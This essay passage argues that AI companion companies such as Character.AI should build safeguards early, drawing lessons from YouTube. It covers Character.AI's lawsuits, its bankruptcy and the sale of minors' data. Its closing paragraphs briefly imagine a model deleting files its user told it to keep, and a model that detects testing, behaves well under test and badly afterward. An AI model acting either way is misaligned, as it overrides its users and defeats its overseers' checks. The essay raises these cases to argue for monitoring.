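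Antonina Vykhrest, who worked on TikTok's digital safety teams and later directed trust and safety at the game company Rockstar, draws the comparison with social media in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (2025). She writes that Character.AI should have learned "several iterations ago" to build safety in from the earliest stages. She advises companies to ask what could go wrong, who is vulnerable and what the worst case is before they build anything. She also says a company making AI companions should have mental health professionals on the team. According to a company post carried by Blockchain.News, Character.AI appointed a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy during 2024, after it had reached its billion-dollar valuation.

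Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its accounts do not show that neglecting safety caused the bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). That exceeded its revenue from all sources even in its best month, which was $5.3 million according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company blamed its legal costs in part but said the business was unsustainable even without them.

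The bankruptcy exposed another of Character.AI's early choices, which was to keep minors' conversations. State attorneys general objected to a sale that would include users' chats, and counted 2.1 million minors among more than 21 million American accounts, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. On December 2 the company named a buyer for the platform at over $32 million and said the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8. If Character.AI had deleted minors' conversations after a short time from the beginning, far less data would have been in dispute.

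### Objections to the comparison

Founders can fairly say that a young company doesn't know how people will use its product and can't pay staff to prepare for every possibility. Walk recalled that YouTube's policy staff did not foresee protest footage. But Character.AI can't claim it lacked the money. It raised $150 million in 2023 and spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to the figures Bot Mutiny relays. Twenty safety specialists at an assumed $200,000 each would have cost $4 million a year, or about nine days of that computing. A startup with little money has a better excuse, but it can often avoid the most obvious risks cheaply by turning some users away, as Character.AI eventually did with minors.

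YouTube added most of its controls late and still became one of the largest media businesses in the world, so early safeguards are plainly not necessary for commercial success. Vykhrest claims that adding safety after launch is "exponentially costlier and less effective," but she gives no figures, and people in her profession gain if companies hire more of them. YouTube's 2019 change is a partial counterexample, since the later studies suggest that its recommendations now seldom lead ordinary viewers to extremism. But much of the harm from the delay fell on viewers and the targets of harassment before 2019, and YouTube had Google's money to get it through the Viacom suit. AI companies may also have less time to correct their mistakes. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as Vykhrest notes, so a fault present at launch can affect a vast number of people before anyone has studied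 it.

Another difference is that YouTube hosted other people's videos, while a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Vykhrest accepts this, writing that social media amplified what users posted, whereas advanced AI systems "actively generate, decide and act." This strengthens the argument for early safeguards, because YouTube could not control what people filmed, but an AI company can train its model before release and check each answer before the user sees it. But it also makes YouTube's methods less useful. YouTube relied on viewers to flag bad videos and on owners to identify their work. A conversation with a chatbot usually has one human participant, who may be a distressed child with no wish to report it. An AI company therefore can't count on outsiders to find its failures and has to build its own ways to detect them, while respecting the privacy of people who say intimate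 things.

The comparison is weakest when a model acts against its instructions without any user trying to misuse it, for example by deleting files its user told it to keep. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with people, whom they can warn, suspend or ban. Banning a user does not correct a model, and every running copy may share the same fault. Vykhrest concedes that advanced models raise new technical problems, including alignment, or getting a model to do what its developers intend.

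YouTube's recommendation system is a closer precedent for AI companies than its moderation. If Chaslot was right, the system promoted conspiracy theories without anyone abusing it, because those videos happened to serve the target the company had set. An AI company can learn from this to examine what it rewards a model for and to let outsiders test the model before release. But outsiders could test YouTube's recommendations with bots because the software had no evident reason to treat a bot differently from a viewer. A model that can detect testing may behave well in the test and badly afterward, so its developer also needs to be able to monitor it in use and stop it. The developer has to build both abilities before launch, because a model that acts on its own can do damage faster than a person can review its actions.
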